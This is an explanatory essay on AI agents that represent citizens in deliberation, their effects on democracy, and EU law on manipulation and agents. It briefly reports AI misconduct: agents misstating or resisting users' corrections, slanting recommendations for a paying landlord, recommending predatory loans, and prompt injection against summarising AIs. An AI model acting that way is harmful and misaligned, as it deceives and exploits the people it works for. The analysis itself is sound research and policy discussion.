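In each discussion, the agent writes an opinion of two to four sentences. It can also read everyone else's opinions and propose a statement for the whole group. Every agent then ranks the proposed statements according to its user's views. The platform compares the statements in pairs, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If none does, a voting rule called the Schulze method picks the winner by comparing chains of victories.

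The result stays open unless the person who started the discussion closes it. When an agent proposes a new statement, the platform puts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. The agents can move the statement up or down later. Users can edit their agent's memory, opinions, rankings and statements at any time. A weekly email shows each user the recent action by her agent that a model rates most likely to misrepresent her.

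By the time of the report, 159 agents had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 deliberations on Habermolt, or about 15 opinions per agent. Most people would join far fewer political discussions themselves.

### Whose opinions are they?

To see whether the agents were expressing their users' own views, Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. Software turned each opinion into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and scored how closely the vectors aligned. A score of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, so a lower average indicates more varied opinions.

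| How the agent produced the opinion | Average similarity | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| From memory, without the user | 0.745 | 766 |
| Submitted by an agent running outside Habermolt | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written by themselves began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Low and colleagues suspect that models give their default view of a topic instead of using the information they have about the person. This would resemble the generic agents' tendency to favour popular films and books. The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, yet their opinions were just as alike, so the problem probably isn't confined to one model.

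But similarity is only indirect evidence about faithfulness. Fifty-four people may really agree, and an agent that made up opinions at random would score well on variety. Habermolt also instructs its agents to state the user's position in the first sentence, which makes similar openings more likely. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who completed those interviews had chosen to, so they may already have had more distinctive views.

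Longer profiles didn't help. Agents that had them gave opinions very slightly more like the others in the same discussion (a correlation of 0.15), though Low and colleagues caution that people with long profiles may be a narrower group. Many profiles may also have contained the wrong information. A page about the resident's work and family may contain nothing about forests, while three questions on the subject might establish her view.

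Interviewing citizens as a remedy can itself influence their answers, as Low and Duys illustrate with a discussion about banning social media for under-15s. A parent will lean towards a ban if their agent asks how worried they are about children's mental health, but against one if it asks whether the state should decide what teenagers do online. Interviews could therefore make opinions more varied without making them more faithful.

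### A statement that everyone can accept

Combining the opinions is a different difficulty. Some agents will reject a statement that specifies who must do what by when, so a statement they can all accept tends to be vague. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten discussions. Two AI judges decided whether each agent's user would prefer the result to a baseline statement that a single model wrote after reading all the opinions. The judges also rated how easily a policymaker could act on the result, from 1 for a bare principle to 5 for a drafted policy.

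| Method | Preferred to the baseline (GPT judge / Claude judge) | How actionable (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's ranking by agents | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that a designer has to choose between a statement that represents people and one that officials can use. The GPT judge's figures support this, but the Claude judge rated the specific statement as almost as representative and much more useful. No users rated the statements. The safest conclusion is that Habermolt's winning statements were vague, since both judges rated them around 2 or below.

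Vagueness can also make representation look better than it is. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), agents drafting policies for invented people reached agreement at the earliest possible round every time. Real disagreements appeared only after the researchers switched the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. If the council's discussion produced a statement that nature and housing both matter, the resident's agent could support it without representing her on anything in dispute.

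### Do people correct their agents?

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. Low and Duys think the more likely explanation is that people don't bother to check when a discussion won't change anything, though it might instead be that the agents were usually right. Users might check more carefully if the council were going to act on the result.

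The few corrections users made suggest how agents get their opinions wrong. Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which users told their agents how an opinion misrepresented them. Some users softened absolute claims, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting", or added a second position that the agent had left out. One asked for simpler language. The first two kinds of correction are unsurprising, because Habermolt tells its agents not to hedge or present both sides. Its designers wanted to avoid bland, balanced summaries, but some people hold qualified views.

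Nine of the twelve exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, a user objected to an opinion in favour of world government by pointing to the failure of Soviet central planning. The agent conceded the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up. About half of the corrections followed an email that picked out especially risky opinions, so these exchanges don't show how often agents are wrong.

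A correction usually updates the agent's memory, which changes what it writes in future but not the opinions it has already submitted elsewhere. If the resident's agent had misstated her view of housing in fifteen discussions, she would have to find and fix each one, so an agent's mistakes create more work as it does more for its user. The platform also can't tell whether she is correcting an error or has changed her mind, in which case the agent's earlier submissions may have been accurate at the time.

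### Some agents argue better than others

Even an agent that understands the resident perfectly could serve her badly if other people's agents argue more effectively. Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents for invented people divided a budget among four priorities. Agents pulled the result closer to their user's wishes when they were told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, when they stated preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later. Influence also varied by model, with Claude Opus 5 having the most and Mistral Large the least. A resident with a brief, polite agent on a weaker model would have less say than a neighbour who felt just as strongly but had a better agent.

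The same paper reports the largest test with real people. Each of 746 Americans tried three ways of dividing a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion themselves, having an agent represent them in one, and giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single AI. They considered the agent process about as fair as taking part themselves, and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately, though one complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

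But the people who took part directly talked to four AI agents playing invented characters, so the experiment can't show how an agent compares with a discussion among neighbours. When the researchers asked participants to imagine discussing policy with other people, the participants split evenly between preferring that and preferring an agent.

In the experiment, participants' own budgets shifted by 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly and by 13.9 after an agent represented them. The small difference suggests that having a representative need not stop people from changing their views. However, no comparison group filled in the budget twice without a discussion in between, so part of each shift may come from people answering inconsistently. These participants had also just been interviewed on the topic and knew that a discussion was taking place, unlike a Habermolt user whose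 agent joins one without telling her.

### The case for a voice in absence

Low and Duys argue that it is often fair to compare an agent with having no voice at all, as when a tenants' committee decides on a rent increase while most tenants are elsewhere. Investment funds also vote on behalf of millions of small investors, and Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of those eligible joined a Vanguard pilot that let them choose a voting policy. An agent could vote proposal by proposal for the other 98%. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025), models that learned absent voters' preferences from past votes made influence more equal over a series of decisions and rarely produced a winner that would otherwise have lost.

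Whether imperfect agents are better than silence depends on whether their errors cancel out. Suppose 10,000 absent residents have agents that are right 75% of the time, and 6,000 of these residents oppose the forest plan while 4,000 support it.

| Who the 2,500 wrong votes belong to | Agents voting against the plan | Agents voting for it |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of each side | 5,500 | 4,500 |
| Opponents only | 3,500 | 6,500 |

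In the first case the agents understate the opposition but still get the majority right. In the second they are equally accurate but get the majority wrong. Gudiño and colleagues found that adding a model's predictions to a small sample gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone, which is some reason for optimism. The similar opinions on Habermolt are a reason for concern, because agents that fall back on the same usual view will tend to make the same mistakes. A council could not tell from the agents' votes alone which case it was in, so it would need to ask a random sample of residents.

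### The case for keeping AI to facilitation

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, would rather use AI to help people take part. They argue that people must do the discussing themselves to change their minds, understand their opponents and justify their views to one another. They also adopt Lazar and Manuali's recommendation to keep language models at arm's length from formal democratic decisions. On this view, an agent may translate the planning file or help the resident phrase her point, but it shouldn't reach conclusions for her.

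This is closer to what governments already do. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026), a policy brief based on joint work with the OECD, examined 50 uses of AI in citizen participation across 22 countries. It found that the most common were analysing public submissions, answering questions as a virtual assistant and translating.

Facilitation can misrepresent people too. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that AI summaries tend to under-represent minority views, and the mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment seemed to disregard unusual criticisms. The resident could write her own comment and still find nothing of it in the summary that councillors read. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies how attackers could hide instructions to the summarising AI in a contribution, to suppress some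 opinions or redirect the group's statement. But with a mediator, the resident can still point to her own words if the summary leaves them out. If an agent wrote her opinion from memory while she was away, there may be no such record of what she thought.

The main drawback of confining AI to facilitation is that people who can't attend remain unheard, however well it facilitates. That seems a weak reason to let agents cast binding votes, given how poorly they have predicted individuals so far. It is a better reason to let them contribute to advisory discussions that would otherwise include only people with time to attend, provided that officials can tell which contributions came from agents.

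An agent's interview could be useful even if the agent then stays out of the discussion. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI asked people to give the arguments for their views but offered no new information. These participants' positions became less extreme, and they felt as much in control as the other participants did. The resident could let her agent question her about the forest in the same way and then write the comment herself.

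## What could agents do to democratic self-government?

An agent may have helped to form a resident's opinion, even if it reports that opinion perfectly. This is the main reason to fear that agents could weaken democratic self-government, but they could also leave citizens better informed and better organised. Both predictions rest more on argument than on measurement.

### Why democracy needs people to have some control over their beliefs

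Coeckelbergh argues that citizens who lack control over their political beliefs don't really govern themselves. AI that reduces this control can therefore weaken democracy even where people vote freely and their votes are counted honestly.

The main example in *AI and Epistemic Agency* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) is Claire, who grew up believing that white people are superior and later learns that science does not support this. In the example, search engines and social media keep showing her that white people in her country are more successful, without explaining why, along with posts by people who share her old belief. Coeckelbergh accepts that she remains free to change her mind, but argues that her surroundings make it harder for her to do so. He compares the effect to a nudge, which also leaves every option open, and adds that it can happen without anyone intending it.

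Coeckelbergh also worries that people who can't tell real videos from fakes may come to doubt their own judgment and turn to experts and machines presented as knowing better. Someone could then ask why people who can't tell truth from falsehood should govern at all. A very accurate agent might have a similar effect, because the resident may stop trusting her own reading of a planning file if the agent always reads it better.

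But the argument holds only if AI leaves people with less control over their political beliefs than the influences it replaces. Showing that AI influences those beliefs isn't enough, because nobody forms them alone.

### Haven't citizens always relied on others?

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) treats chatbots as the latest of many political intermediaries. Voters take cues from parties instead of studying policy, and in the 1950s Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld described opinion leaders as intermediaries between the mass media and the public. Coeckelbergh concedes that villages and one-sided newspapers limited what people heard long before AI, and that researchers disagree about how much social media confines people to like-minded company.

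Earlier alarms also give grounds for doubt. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) note that the firm Cambridge Analytica seems to have exaggerated its power to manipulate voters, and that faked content had so far been almost irrelevant to democracy's troubles. When a new campaign tool gives one side an advantage, the other side tends to adopt it by the next election.

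For these reasons, citizens can't be expected to work everything out for themselves, but a voter can rely on others and still keep a good deal of control. If she follows her trade union's advice, she usually knows what the union wants, hears its opponents criticise it and can stop listening. An agent could make all three harder.

An agent's summary may reach only one person, so neither her neighbours nor a journalist can see what it left out, whereas a newspaper prints the same words for everyone and its rivals can answer it. An agent's influence could also be continuous, because politics comes up during ordinary tasks. Zu examined 4.3 million chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 and found political content in 3.9% of them. People mostly wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and seldom stated an opinion. The conversations came from public datasets and may not be typical,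 but they suggest that an agent would have most of its chances to influence people during practical tasks, when they may not be on their guard.

An agent can also combine jobs that different people used to do. If a newspaper misdescribes the forest, the friend who advises the resident or the councillor who speaks for her may notice. If her agent informs her, advises her and writes to the council, the same mistake can pass through all three stages without anyone else noticing. Lazar and Cuéllar warn that the big platforms' agents could become "universal intermediaries" that stand between people and everything they do online.

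Models can already do part of this work well. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages about German and Dutch parties and asked where each party stood on an issue. Other models then scored the answers for accuracy, impartiality and suitable confidence. With clear passages about the German parties, the average score was 97%. It fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one. The models also toned down strong political language. So an agent may explain a clear manifesto reliably but sound too certain about an evasive one, and a voter may not realise that the party never took a clear position.

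### Why a small shared bias matters more than large separate errors

Suppose ten million people vote on two options, A and B, and support is exactly even. One voter in ten misunderstands something and votes against her own view, and each of these mistakes is independent of the others. That makes a million mistakes, but about half help A and half help B. Chance would typically leave a margin of only about 2,000 votes. (If one side started clearly ahead, the mistakes would shrink its lead but almost never change the winner.)

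Now suppose that nobody makes such mistakes, but 40% of voters use assistants with the same slight tilt, and the tilt moves 1% of those users from A to B. That is 0.4% of all voters. A's share falls by 0.4 percentage points and B's rises by the same amount, so the margin moves by 0.8 points.

| | Voters who switch | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate mistakes by 10% of voters | 1,000,000 | About 2,000 votes, in either direction |
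| A shared tilt that moves 1% of the 40% who use assistants | 40,000 | 80,000 votes towards B |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast. The general formula is

change in margin = 2 × u × m × d

Here u is the share of voters who use assistants and m is the share of those users whose vote the tilt changes. The last term, d, is the share of users whose assistants lean towards B minus the share whose assistants lean towards A. In the example every assistant leans towards B, so d is 1. If a quarter of users had assistants that leaned towards A instead, d would be 0.5 and the margin would move by 0.4 points.

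Real values could be much lower. Peters and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters used conversational AI during the 2024 British general election. Even 1% may be too high for m, since eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by only about a point on a policy few people had firm views about. But the losing side couldn't copy a tilt in people's assistants as it could a campaign tool, and might not know the tilt existed.

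The size of d depends on how similar the assistants are. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google estimate the chances of 568 events that had already happened or failed to happen. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable for both models and people, because a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. Opinions are closer to politics than forecasts are, and *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that most pairs of models tend to lean the same way across opinion topics.

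None of this shows that users come to share the models' leanings. Spiro looked for such an effect on an online forecasting site after ChatGPT's launch and found none beyond forecasters' general movement towards the truth. The test was weak, with only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and it covered unusually skilled forecasters. Even before ChatGPT, these forecasters' errors seemed to follow much the same pattern across subjects as the models' do. If models mostly repeat biases that people already have, they will change people's views less.

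*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) warns that even weak biases in widely used models could shift the distribution of political beliefs, but notes that models readily adopt the views of either American party when prompted to. Agents that adapt to their users might do less to shift everyone's views in the same direction and more to confirm what each person already thinks.

A tilt can arise by accident from similar training, but a company could also introduce one on purpose. Its effect would then depend on how many people used that company's agents. Lazar and Cuéllar observed in 2025 that many companies could train leading models and that running them was getting cheaper. But they doubted that a competitive market in agents would last without deliberate support, because online platforms had consolidated. Coeckelbergh is also pessimistic, because people once expected the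 internet to spread power more widely. Competition would help if one company favoured a party, since its users could leave, but it would help much less if all the companies' models shared the same bias.

### Surveillance, isolation and floods of comments

An agent's profile could expose its user's politics to a company or a government. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, notes that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about one employee or informant for every 60 inhabitants. AI could do much of that watching at a fraction of the cost. Page also cites a study in which local unrest in China increased the government's demand for facial recognition, which is evidence that a state buys AI to control dissent. It is conjecture that governments will use agents' profiles in the same way, but citizens who feared this might stop asking their agents about politics.

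Agents might also reduce contact between citizens. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that members of a citizens' assembly form bonds and take joint responsibility for their proposals, which doesn't happen when an AI combines people's opinions. If the resident's agent deals with the council, she may never meet the neighbours who want new homes. This, too, is conjecture, and the loss depends on what the agent replaces. Zu points out that some requests to chatbots would otherwise have gone to no one, and people in the three-week trial of sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with others.

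Officials could receive more agent-written comments than they can use. People already ask chatbots to draft messages to elected officials, though Zu's data can't show how many they send. A councillor can infer that someone who spent an evening writing a letter cares about the issue, and Lazar and Cuéllar count such signals of effort among the benefits of participation. If agents sent 20,000 comments on the forest, councillors couldn't tell how many came from people with strong feelings and how many were sent only because people forgot to change a setting. Councillors might then ignore all the comments, though this is conjecture. Comments that take little effort would also give a voice to people who can't spare an evening or don't write confidently.

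Finally, effects too small to worry about in any one system might add up. In *The silent accumulation*, Šucha (2026) compares everyday AI systems to low doses of pollution and suggests that heavy delegation could weaken the independent judgement that democracy needs. Šucha calls this hypothesis speculative and says it would count against it if people who delegate heavily in some areas remained just as good at making decisions in others.

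### Could people gradually lose their influence?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over their societies without any AI seizing power. Governments respond to citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, work in offices and serve in armies. Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. If AI did most of this work, governments would have less reason to listen, and elections might continue but decide less. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get their income from sources such as oil and depend less on their taxpayers.

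They also expect losses in the economy, culture and government to reinforce one another. If AI took over most paid work, for example, a government might tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and it would no longer need their taxes. Loyal agents wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because institutions could stop needing people even if every agent did exactly what its user asked.

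This is a prediction, and the comparison with oil states supports only one step of it. Even that step has exceptions, since Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance, conflict and changes in public attitudes that could stop the process. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, arguing that people may not coordinate in time and that companies and countries that hold back will lose out to those that don't. Jedlička gives good reasons to think the outcome isn't inevitable, but not to think resistance would succeed.

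Agents that act for citizens are only a small part of this account. Kulveit and colleagues even include them among the possible remedies, proposing "AI delegates" that could faithfully advocate for people's interests and keep up with a faster-moving world.

### How agents could strengthen democracy

Citizens could use agents to check what politicians tell them. Page imagines an agent comparing a politician's claim with the evidence and with the same politician's past statements, which takes more time and expertise than most voters have. He cites an experiment with about 3,000 people in which using AI to investigate political questions made them more accurate and better at telling true information from false. The result counts against the fear that asking an AI leaves people worse informed. Ordinary internet searches produced similar gains, but an agent might help more people if it checked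 claims without being asked, since many voters never search.

Page suggests that politicians might make fewer dubious claims if voters could check them almost immediately. That would work only if enough voters cared whether the claims were true. Automated scrutiny has already worked in the narrower area of parliamentary expenses. In 2016, Brazilian activists launched *Operação Serenata de Amor*, whose software, Rosie, flags suspicious expenses claims by members of parliament and makes the results public. Rosie isn't a personal agent, but a personal agent could show such results to the voters concerned.

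Explaining policy and official documents may be even more useful, and is close to what people already ask chatbots to do. Zu notes that complicated procedures deter people from claiming benefits or contesting decisions, especially people with few resources. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which Sharoff argues that public debate favours those who already know its vocabulary. AI could put official language into plain words and help people turn everyday experience into an argument that others recognise. The resident might know that half her street walks in the forest every weekend, but not that planners call this "amenity value". Sharoff also warns that the AI's help may be biased or false, but if it is accurate, the resident gains more control over her political beliefs and a better chance of acting on them.

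Agents might also protect people from manipulation. Lazar and Cuéllar call such agents "shields" and suggest they could hide users' digital traces and warn users when an AI companion is trying to steer them. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) adds that agents could help in high-stakes dealings where the other side knows much more than the user. These are proposals, but Orchinik and Rand's experiment gives them some indirect support, since a few sentences of warning halved the effect of persuasive AI.

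A shield would need to read the messages it filtered, so it would build up the kind of profile that a government or company might want. It would also have to distinguish manipulation from arguments that its user dislikes. Lazar and Cuéllar acknowledge that people could use agents to screen out anything that contradicts their politics.

Agents could also make it easier to organise. Opponents of the forest plan have to find one another, agree on what they want, read the rules and keep going for months. Many campaigns fail because nobody has the time, and agents could do much of this work. Lazar and Cuéllar suggest that civil society groups could use them to consult millions of members and form coalitions. According to *Agentic Inequality* (2025), agents could strengthen grassroots groups if access is broad but might otherwise amplify the influence of elites. The developer could use agents too,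 but it can already pay lawyers and planning consultants, so cheap help should make more difference to the residents, provided their agents are nearly as good.

There is little evidence for these benefits or for many of the harms. Lazar and Cuéllar observe that academics tend to demand more proof of a new technology's benefits than of its dangers. Judged by the same standard, an agent that helps residents organise is at least as plausible as one that keeps them apart.

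### What the hopeful case depends on

The people who make this case attach conditions. Page says that agents must serve each person's interests, and that market forces, transparency and competition must limit companies' power to shape what AI tells people. Lazar and Cuéllar want democratic states to support open, decentralised access to leading models. They say a protective agent should be "truly and exclusively focused on defending" its user's interests, within the law. Enríquez and colleagues fear that people will let AI form their opinions. They would make its help optional, have it offer several choices instead of one recommendation, and require a person to approve what it writes.

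Open access would make it harder for a few companies to control what citizens hear, and would help people who can't afford an expensive agent. That help would matter more if public services came to expect everyone to have an agent, a danger that *Agentic Inequality* raises. But open models could still share a bias if their developers trained them on similar material.

An agent's loyalty to its user also has limits. An agent loyal to the resident's present wishes may flatter her, while one loyal to what she would want on reflection has to guess what that is. Loyal agents could also do harm together if each kept sending the council comments because that slightly helped its own user, and the council eventually stopped reading them.

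Lazar and Cuéllar also would not let agents make some decisions, however good the agents become. They think citizens should set the political agenda, work out together what they want and make the final choices themselves. People who lose a vote need to be able to see how the decision was made and challenge it, and ordinary citizens can't inspect how a model works. Taking part can also change what people want. For example, the resident might care more about families waiting for homes after meeting them than after reading her agent's report.

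## Which laws and company rules apply now?

An agent that secretly favours a paying landlord probably breaks consumer law in the European Union and the United States. The EU's AI Act also bans manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause serious harm. Most laws written specifically to protect the mind cover signals from the nervous system, so they don't apply to an agent that reads only text. Consumer law deals with commerce, so it does little to stop an agent from slanting what a resident reads about a forest.

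### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission adopted guidelines on it two days later, but they are not binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, a regulator has to show a forbidden technique, a distorted decision and significant harm.

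The EU AI Act's ban covers subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Despite the word "purposefully", the Act covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. So a company probably couldn't defend itself by showing that its model had picked up the tactic in training. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, which might cover an agent that nags the resident every morning about her neighbours' jobs.

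The technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision and lead her to one she wouldn't otherwise have made. This is hard to prove for a single tenant, because nobody knows which flat she would have chosen without the technique. It is easier to prove for a group, because a regulator could test a company's own agent with and without the sponsor's instructions, much as the Princeton researchers did with books.

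Significant harm is the hardest element to show. It can be physical, psychological or financial, and under the guidelines regulators should consider how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists some systems that the Commission considers unlikely to cause significant harm, including companion systems designed to be more engaging, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. The Commission also doesn't regard personalised advertising as inherently manipulative.

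Suppose the tenant's agent avoids asking about noise because the landlord of flat A has paid for the introduction, and she ends up with a flat she wouldn't have chosen. The slanted questions could well count as a manipulative technique, but a noisy bedroom probably isn't significant harm. The Act also counts harm to groups, so a regulator could argue that small losses to a million tenants add up, but that argument is much less certain than one based on serious harm to one person.

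The predatory loans that GPT-5.1 recommended in Wu and colleagues' tests would be a stronger case. Recommending them might also breach a second ban, on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. This ban requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a manipulative technique. The guidelines give the example of an AI system that targets people in dire financial trouble with advertisements for predatory financial products. The guidelines don't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, so a regulator would have to use the first ban against an agent that exploited it.

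Colarocco (2026) objects in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that the Act bans a technology instead of a harm. An endlessly scrolling feed that a company tuned with ordinary statistics can manipulate people without legally being an AI system. This gap matters for social media but hardly matters for personal agents, which are AI systems on any reasonable reading.

The bans are harder to apply to political influence, because it isn't obvious what significant harm a resident suffers when she sends a comment that misstates her view. The Act also classes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. A general assistant with an unintended political bias probably isn't in this category.

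Amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk uses of this kind by 16 months, to December 2027, but didn't roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes. They also added two bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, these cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. Neither ban changes the rules on manipulation.

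### Emotion recognition at work and at school

The AI Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it allows emotion recognition, but treats it as high-risk and requires users of such systems to inform the people analysed. This duty is one of the Act's transparency rules, which have applied since 2 August 2026, although other parts of the Act were delayed (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

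All these rules depend on biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour. The guidelines therefore cover systems that infer emotions from how someone types but not from what they write, so this ban wouldn't apply to an employer's agent that concluded from staff emails that people were unhappy. The distinction makes sense for limiting surveillance of the body but not for protecting mental privacy, because words can reveal as much as keystrokes do.

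### Is an inferred state of mind sensitive data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers inferences about identifiable people as well as facts they disclose. A company that provides an agent needs a legal basis for making these inferences and must use them only for purposes it has specified. Users can ask for a copy of their data, have mistakes corrected and object to profiling for direct marketing. For example, if an agent had recorded a passing symptom as a "persistent dry cough", the user could insist on a correction.

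Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, including data about health, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. A company generally needs the person's explicit consent or another specific exemption to use such data. States of mind aren't a category of their own, so whether the stricter rules apply depends on what the agent infers.

| What the agent infers | Likely status under the GDPR |
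|---|---|
| The tenant is depressed | Special category, as health data |
| The resident opposes the council's housing policy | Special category, as a political opinion |
| The tenant is lonely, impatient or easily flattered | Ordinary personal data |
| The tenant is desperate to move and would pay more | Ordinary personal data |

The EU's Court of Justice has read the special categories broadly. In 2022 it held that a partner's name can fall within them because the name can indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the protection applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. So an agent's guess that the tenant is depressed should be protected even if it is wrong.

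Colarocco argues that profiles of people's personality and susceptibility, inferred from online behaviour, fall outside the special categories of data even though they make people easier to manipulate. He seems right about a personality score alone, but he goes too far in saying that such profiling need not involve any specially protected data. Under the Court's rulings, a profile that reveals someone's health or politics probably does. The law is weak in giving only ordinary protection to the data in the last two rows of the table, which a salesman would find most useful.

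EU governments and the European Parliament are still negotiating changes to the GDPR. White reported in October 2026 that the governments want to keep the current definition of personal data (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Hidden payments under European consumer and platform law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 fits the case of the paid landlord much better than the AI Act does. It bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive sales practices, and it applies to any trader targeting consumers in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). A regulator has to show that a practice is likely to make the average consumer take a commercial decision she wouldn't otherwise take, but doesn't have to show that it causes significant harm.

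Since 2022, the practices that the law treats as unfair in all circumstances have included giving consumers search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. If a court accepted that a request to an agent is a search query, an agent that put flat A first because of an undisclosed $200 payment would very likely break this rule. Even if this rule did not apply, hiding the commercial purpose of a recommendation can be a misleading omission. A company can comply by disclosing the payment, although the book experiments suggest that a label alone may not help much.

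The Digital Services Act adds limited protection. It bans manipulative interfaces only on online platforms, and excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It also bans platforms from using special categories of data to target advertisements. The largest platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, one of the few duties that could apply to political bias nobody paid for. But an agent that reads email and books trains may not count as a platform or search engine, so this duty may cover only its search function, or not apply at all.

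If a party paid for the slant, EU rules on political advertising would also matter. Since October 2025, these rules have required labels on paid political messages and limited the use of personal data to target them.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive and set the first EU rules specifically for agents that make contracts for consumers. The law professor Christoph Busch calls the package the biggest reform of EU consumer law in 20 years, and notes that neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act regulates shopping agents (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026, in *Digitalregeln*). Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text. The rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and under the timetable they may not all bind companies until 2030.

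Article 26 would make consumers choose, when they first use an agent, how much freedom it has. The tenant could choose to confirm every contract, to confirm only those that meet criteria she sets, such as a price above some limit, or to let the agent sign without asking. She could change her choice at any time. Dolejš explains in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the definition of an agent applies even when the user approves every purchase, and that it may include simpler tools that follow fixed rules because it isn't tied to the AI Act.

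The most important rule here covers conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose it and get the consumer's confirmation, even if she has told it to act alone. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (William Fry, Legal 500, 2026) concludes that the rule makes "autonomy the privilege of the unconflicted". An agent funded by subscriptions could book a hotel while its user slept, but one funded by commissions, as Meta plans for Muse, would need her confirmation first.

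That inconvenience may do more good than the disclosure or the confirmation itself, because it would give a company that wants to market its agent as fully autonomous a reason to give up commissions.

The rule also has gaps. It doesn't cover financial services, so it wouldn't apply to the predatory loans. It covers payments to the agent's provider, so it might not apply to a listings service that earns a referral fee without the provider's knowledge. And an agent that can recommend products but not buy them doesn't seem to meet the definition, so its users would have to rely on the general rules on misleading practices.

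Other parts of the proposal would apply to agents and everything else online. Every trader with an online interface would have to avoid designs likely to deceive or manipulate, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some infringements that affect several countries. A ban on using special categories of data to target advertisements would extend beyond platforms. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog found no sign of it in the proposal's article on targeted advertising. A company that inferred the tenant was lonely could therefore still use that inference to choose her advertisements, unless the general rules on unfair practices prevented it.

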